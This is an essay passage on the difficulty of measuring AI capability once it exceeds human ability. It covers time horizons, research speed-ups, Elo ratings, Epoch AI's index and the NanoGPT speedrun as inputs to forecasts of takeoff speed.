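For tasks much longer than an AI's time horizon, you're better off hiring a person. If an AI is better than people at tasks of every length, there is no length at which a person is the better choice, and the horizon is infinite. The AI Futures forecasters conclude that the trend in time horizons must eventually rise faster than any exponential. That may be right, but the acceleration would partly result from the choice of unit. An AI could improve at a steady pace and its horizon would still become infinite the day it passed people on the longest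 tasks.

Research speed-ups have the same problem. A speed-up of 100 means that AI does in a year what people would have done in a century. If people would never have made a discovery, the speed-up is infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this and aren't sure how to deal with it.

An AI can be clearly more capable than humans even without a common unit for measuring both. AI Futures Project compares this to a jumbo jet, which is larger than a person however you define size. But a forecast of takeoff speed must also estimate how far AI will exceed human ability, and by when.

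Chess ratings still work above the human range. A comment under a post by AI Futures Project remarks that a person can't tell an engine rated 3300 from one rated 3700. Matches between the engines can show the difference, since by the Elo formula the stronger one should score about 91%. Machines can always be rated against other machines, but a 400-point gap only measures how well one does against the other, not whether its better moves have any value outside the game. This method also needs a contest with a clear winner. Some websites rank chatbots with Elo ratings too, but those ratings depend on people voting for the better answer, and they may not be able to tell two superhuman answers apart.

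Epoch AI's capabilities index doesn't use human timings either, and Epoch AI says it requires no assumptions about how task length affects performance. But once the best models get nearly everything right, someone has to write harder questions and be able to check the answers. A model's score also doesn't show what the model can do that a person can't.

Physical units are enough to measure some work. The NanoGPT speedrun measures training time, so improvements made by people and by AIs can be compared in seconds. Greenblatt suggests extrapolating such measures where they exist, such as how much algorithmic progress a researcher gets from a given amount of computing power. You could give two AIs the same chips for a month and see which one finds the better training method. This wouldn't require a human judge, but it would cover only one kind of research, and you wouldn't learn how far behind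 them a human team would have finished.
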